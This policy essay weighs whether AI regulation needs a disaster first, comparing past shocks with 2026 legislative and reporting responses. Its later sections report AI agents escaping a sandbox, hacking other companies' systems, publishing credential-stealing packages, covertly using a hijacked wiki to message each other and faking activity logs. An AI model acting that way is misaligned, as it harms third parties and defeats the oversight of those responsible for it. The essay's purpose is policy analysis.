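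The two conventions that followed Chernobyl were narrow, which people who say AI needs its own Chernobyl tend to leave out. Neither set rules for building or running a reactor safely. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants came only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl, but internationally it led to a non-binding action plan. The strongest national response came from Germany, whose parliament voted within months to close all the country's reactors by 2022. This was mostly a return to an earlier decision, since Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and loosened it in 2010.

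In medicine, a single shock rescued a US drug bill. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Relatively few American families suffered because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, but by June 1962 opponents had badly weakened his bill. The *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story that July, and President Kennedy signed a strengthened law in October.

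The best-known provision of the 1962 US drug law, passed after the thalidomide scandal, requires companies to prove that a drug works. But thalidomide did work as a sedative. It was unsafe, and companies already had to demonstrate safety under a 1938 law, which Frances Kelsey of the FDA had used to block it. Other parts of the new law were more closely related to the scandal. The manufacturer had sent the drug to more than a thousand American doctors as an experiment, and the law tightened control of trials and required patients' consent. It left out Kefauver's measures on prices, which were the original reason for his hearings. The scandal gave Congress a reason to pass a drug law, but the law's content came largely from the draft that was already available.

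### The case for preparing in advance

In each of these cases, the rule that was passed quickly relied on something already in place, such as an agency, guidelines, an old statute or a stalled bill. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also built on earlier work, though no disaster preceded it. Chemists had warned of the danger in 1974, and diplomats had agreed on a framework convention in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

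For someone who wants AI rules, preparation is therefore worth more than waiting, even if a large shock is likely. Unlike waiting, it can make a warning clearer and a response better. Drafts prepared in advance are also useful if the opportunity comes from an election or a popular product, as with ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion and cite an uncomfortable precedent. American officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government used the attacks of September 11, 2001 to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them.

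That precedent also supports the best objection to preparing policies in advance, which is that a ready-made policy can pass because it is ready, whether or not it suits the event. Opponents of strict rules prepare too, and a company that has already drafted a voluntary scheme can offer it the day after an accident.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in August 2026 that no disaster is needed to change AI policy. The record supports him on moderate rules, since the EU and the American states that have regulated the most capable models did so without a catastrophe. Existing laws don't settle the harder question of whether a government would halt or slow AI development without one.

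### What followed the July breach

The breach comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than ChatGPT's launch did. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed an identifiable company, and most of the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time. But it was small compared with an oil spill or a reactor fire, so it can test the argument about warning shots but not the one about catastrophes.

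| Date in 2026 | Response | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | No |
| September 29 | White House accord with six AI companies | No |
| October 4 | President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | No |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, but under existing law |
| Early December | SAFE AI Act draft, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | No |
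| December 4 | Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the EU plans formal investigations of both companies | Existing law |

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, came first. Its main requirement is that developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Baeza Garcia reported that it would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

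Congress then slowed down. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A week later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

The White House acted sooner, by agreement with the companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also said they would work to keep their tools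 from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". That promise plainly comes from the summer's events. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

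Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026), which is much broader than safety. In December the force got the companies to agree to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

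Regulators could use existing powers to compel answers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It can generally act against a company that breaks a public promise, so the accord may indirectly gain some legal force. The European Commission can use the AI Act, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, an October article in The Next Web.

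### How much of this did the breach cause?

The three bills of early December are much stronger than anything Congress had considered before. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that they share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

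The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which reads like a response to Hugging Face's experience. Two Democrats and one Republican sponsor the bill, which they announced on November 19 in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

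Trahan's bill allows a before-and-after comparison because she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had published an early version on June 4, the month before the breach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Developers would have to cover models used only inside the company and the possibility of a model getting around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

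So the draft already dealt with the kind of failure that happened in July. Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from that week, calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The breach may have hurried the sponsors, but it was not the source of the text. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version already included independent audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state.

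The largest documented change by December is that the bill now leaves stronger state laws alone, whereas the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The power to block models also appears to be new. But the stronger bill no longer carries the name of Obernolte, its leading Republican, though Trahan says they are still talking.

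Events other than the breach could also explain all this. In the first week of June, advocacy groups were running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against the override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unusual hacking abilities. Trump's order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models fits that dating. It came a few days before the June draft, so it can't have been a response to the events of July.

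Industry warnings mattered too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) cited both the alarm of experts and executives and researchers losing control of AI agents as reasons to legislate. By then the breach was not the only incident, because Anthropic had also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Groups lobbying the Senate in September cited a summer of incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. This looks more like Kingdon's run of plane crashes than one decisive shock.

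The midterm elections may also have influenced policy. The White House met AI executives five weeks before the vote, when data centres had become a local grievance and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Democrats won control of the Congress that takes office in January, so a Democrat drafting a bill in December had less need than in June to offer Republicans an override of state law. That alone could explain much of the change in Trahan's text.

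The breach probably explains the Kill Switch Act's timing and the accord's promise about hacking. It probably also made the December bills go further. But the federal effort to regulate frontier models was already under way before July, so the breach did not start it.

### What is binding now

Five months after the breach, the United States has no new federal statute on frontier models. The binding American rules are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three, in California, New York and Illinois, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Trahan's office had already listed all three in June among the laws her draft would absorb, so the breach did not prompt them. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also predate the breach.

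Five months is a short time for Congress to pass a law. It took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though that disaster was much larger and Congress had years of earlier drafts to work from. Any AI bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will have to start again in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, so even if the new Congress passed it at once, they would not apply until mid-2028.

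## Whether lawmakers should wait for proof of harm

Lawmakers have responded mostly to named victims, ready drafts and favourable politics, but we can't infer from that when they should act. A legislature could pass a good rule because of one upsetting story, or wait for solid evidence and act too late.

Evidence about AI's risks tends to arrive more slowly than AI improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

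### Three views on how much evidence is enough

Many people in the technology industry want legislators to wait for demonstrated harm. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave most of their arguments in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that predictions of AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis, and that most of the bad things people might do with AI are already crimes. He also warned that big AI companies would use regulation to shut out smaller rivals, and that the greatest risk was China dominating AI. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a milder version of the argument. It praises SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, for addressing demonstrated risks and requiring disclosure rather than approval before release.

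The worry about incumbents gained some support in August 2026. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring stricter cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes a technology executive who doubts that competitors could absorb the costs as easily as OpenAI. The argument about China is weaker, at least against disclosure rules. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

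Existing law can address some of these harms, but usually after they happen. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, using a general law against unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then provided little beyond public material in response to subpoenas. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. If the state is right, even a prosecutor with subpoena power could not get a full list of incidents.

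In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies and a way to shut their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create false confidence. Less than two years after the veto, the Hugging Face breach involved the kind of loss of control that the members of Congress had called hypothetical. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill and was running for Congress, told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach, though nobody can test the claim. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

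Many AI ethics scholars reject the idea that evidence is lacking. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored present harms, including exploited workers, data taken without permission and the rapid spread of synthetic media. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and label what their systems produce. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also treats talk of superhuman AI as a distraction from the power that companies already hold.

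These scholars are right that lawmakers don't need to predict anything to regulate a hiring program that already discriminates. But proof of one harm can't justify every rule. A bias audit would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet, and the breach makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as imaginary. The two concerns may overlap most on disclosure rules, since regulators need information about the systems to address either one.

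A third group would use the first rules to gather the missing evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because companies choose what to disclose and familiar harms are easier to measure than unprecedented ones. They compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries used similar language to delay regulation. They propose 15 goals for governments, such as registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

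The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong. Someone who asks for proof may be sincere. Governments can also use rules that gather evidence to put off stronger ones, by commissioning another report.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues view the phrase more favorably in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*. They want policy both to rest on credible evidence and to help generate it, for example by encouraging safety tests before release and protecting independent researchers. In practice, this is close to what Casper and his co-authors propose. The main difference is that Casper's group worries most about delay, while Bommasani's puts more weight on deciding what counts as good evidence.

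### What waiting costs

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows where much of this disagreement lies. Suppose a rule does 5 units of harm to society whenever it passes, but fully prevents a particular disaster. Without the rule, there is a 10 per cent chance of the disaster, which would do 100 units of harm. If the disaster is on its way, let *q* be the chance that a warning comes early enough for lawmakers to pass the rule and prevent it.

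Acting now costs 5. Waiting costs nothing in the 90 per cent of cases where no disaster is coming. In the other 10 per cent, lawmakers either get a usable warning and pay 5 for the rule, or get none and lose 100. The average cost of waiting is therefore

0.1 × [100(1 − *q*) + 5*q*] = 10(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*.

If *q* is 0.9, waiting costs 1.45 on average and is clearly better than acting. If *q* is 0.2, roughly the value from the previous section's illustration of the three steps, waiting costs 8.1 on average and is clearly worse. Waiting and acting cost the same when *q* is about 0.53. Two people could therefore agree on the size of the danger and the cost of the rule, yet disagree about waiting because one expects a usable warning and the other doesn't.

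The calculation leaves out false alarms and compares only average losses, which is a doubtful basis for deciding if nobody would recover from the disaster. Other assumptions favour waiting. If the chance of disaster is below 5 per cent, waiting has the lower average loss whatever *q* is. The worry about entrenching bad rules can be included by assuming that a rule written early would prevent only half the danger. Acting now would then bring an average loss of 10 (5 from the rule and 5 from the remaining risk), and the average loss from waiting could never be higher.

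The third group in effect proposes spending a little to raise *q*. Suppose a reporting law costs 0.5 and raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.7. Lawmakers who pass it and then wait face an average cost of 3.85, less than if they acted at once or simply waited. But if the law raises *q* only to 0.3, the average cost is 7.65, hardly better than simply waiting. The case for mandatory reporting as a middle course therefore depends on whether governments learn something from the reports that they would not otherwise have learned in time.

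### Who must report what

SB 53 is the clearest attempt at such a law. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, which the state then checks. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The Carnegie report is a sympathetic source, as one contributor now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the companies' reports.

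New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. The EU's duty belongs to the AI Act's stricter tier, for models with "systemic risk".

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
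| What | "Critical safety incidents" | Same definition | "Serious incidents" |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

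New York opened registration for large developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act a week later. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Europe's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds firmer deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

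### Whether the 2026 breaches were reportable

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

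KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the gap to the exclusion for evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had not set out to provoke deception or a real attack. They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, before outside investigators found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes deception easier to show, but a company could still argue that a break-in with no injuries and little financial damage doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

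LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the Act required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, damage to critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, which lawyers tend to read as physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind courts.

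The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the breach. The Act more plausibly covered the breach because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part and went on sale on July 9, during the incident. A developer might not have to report a similar breach that involved only unreleased models.

OpenAI's other incidents show how much depends on whether the company reports them. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

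OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki. Its agents had taken over the wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts to send each other messages. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Outside researchers had found the takeover after all the monitoring in place missed it, and a duty to report does little good if the company doesn't notice the incident.

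### What the public can see, and what the laws miss

The public will see very little of what companies report. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish a yearly summary that combines reports and removes names, trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. New York also exempts its reports from its public records law. Publishing a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker, and companies may be franker in private. But most of what people know about the 2026 breaches comes from the companies' own announcements, the victims, journalists and outside researchers.

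Even regulators may learn little about an incident. A report under California's SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved a model used inside the company, and a "short and plain" description. LawAI points out that the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order a technical investigation or a follow-up. When OpenAI let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach, it let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

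The most serious gap in SB 53 is that it mostly requires reports only after someone has been hurt. If a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. This is nearly the opposite of what would raise *q*, because a report made after a disaster can't help prevent it. LawAI proposes that developers report near misses, as well as events such as an escape from controls or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. The proposal would also cover all of a frontier developer's models, since smaller ones may soon be as capable as those above the computing threshold.

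There are good reasons not to make every incident reportable. A small office could be overwhelmed by minor reports, and a spokesperson for California's office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The fear of lawsuits that McGregor described is another reason, since California's case against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told investigators and could lead other companies to disclose less. LawAI suggests that the EU follow aviation's example and protect companies from sanctions when they report incidents, though full protection would be hard to defend where a company had been reckless.

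California has started to revise its law. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued in September, cites AI agents defeating their developers' security protocols. It directs officials to recommend changes, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover loss of control. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027 still use the definition that left out the Hugging Face breach.
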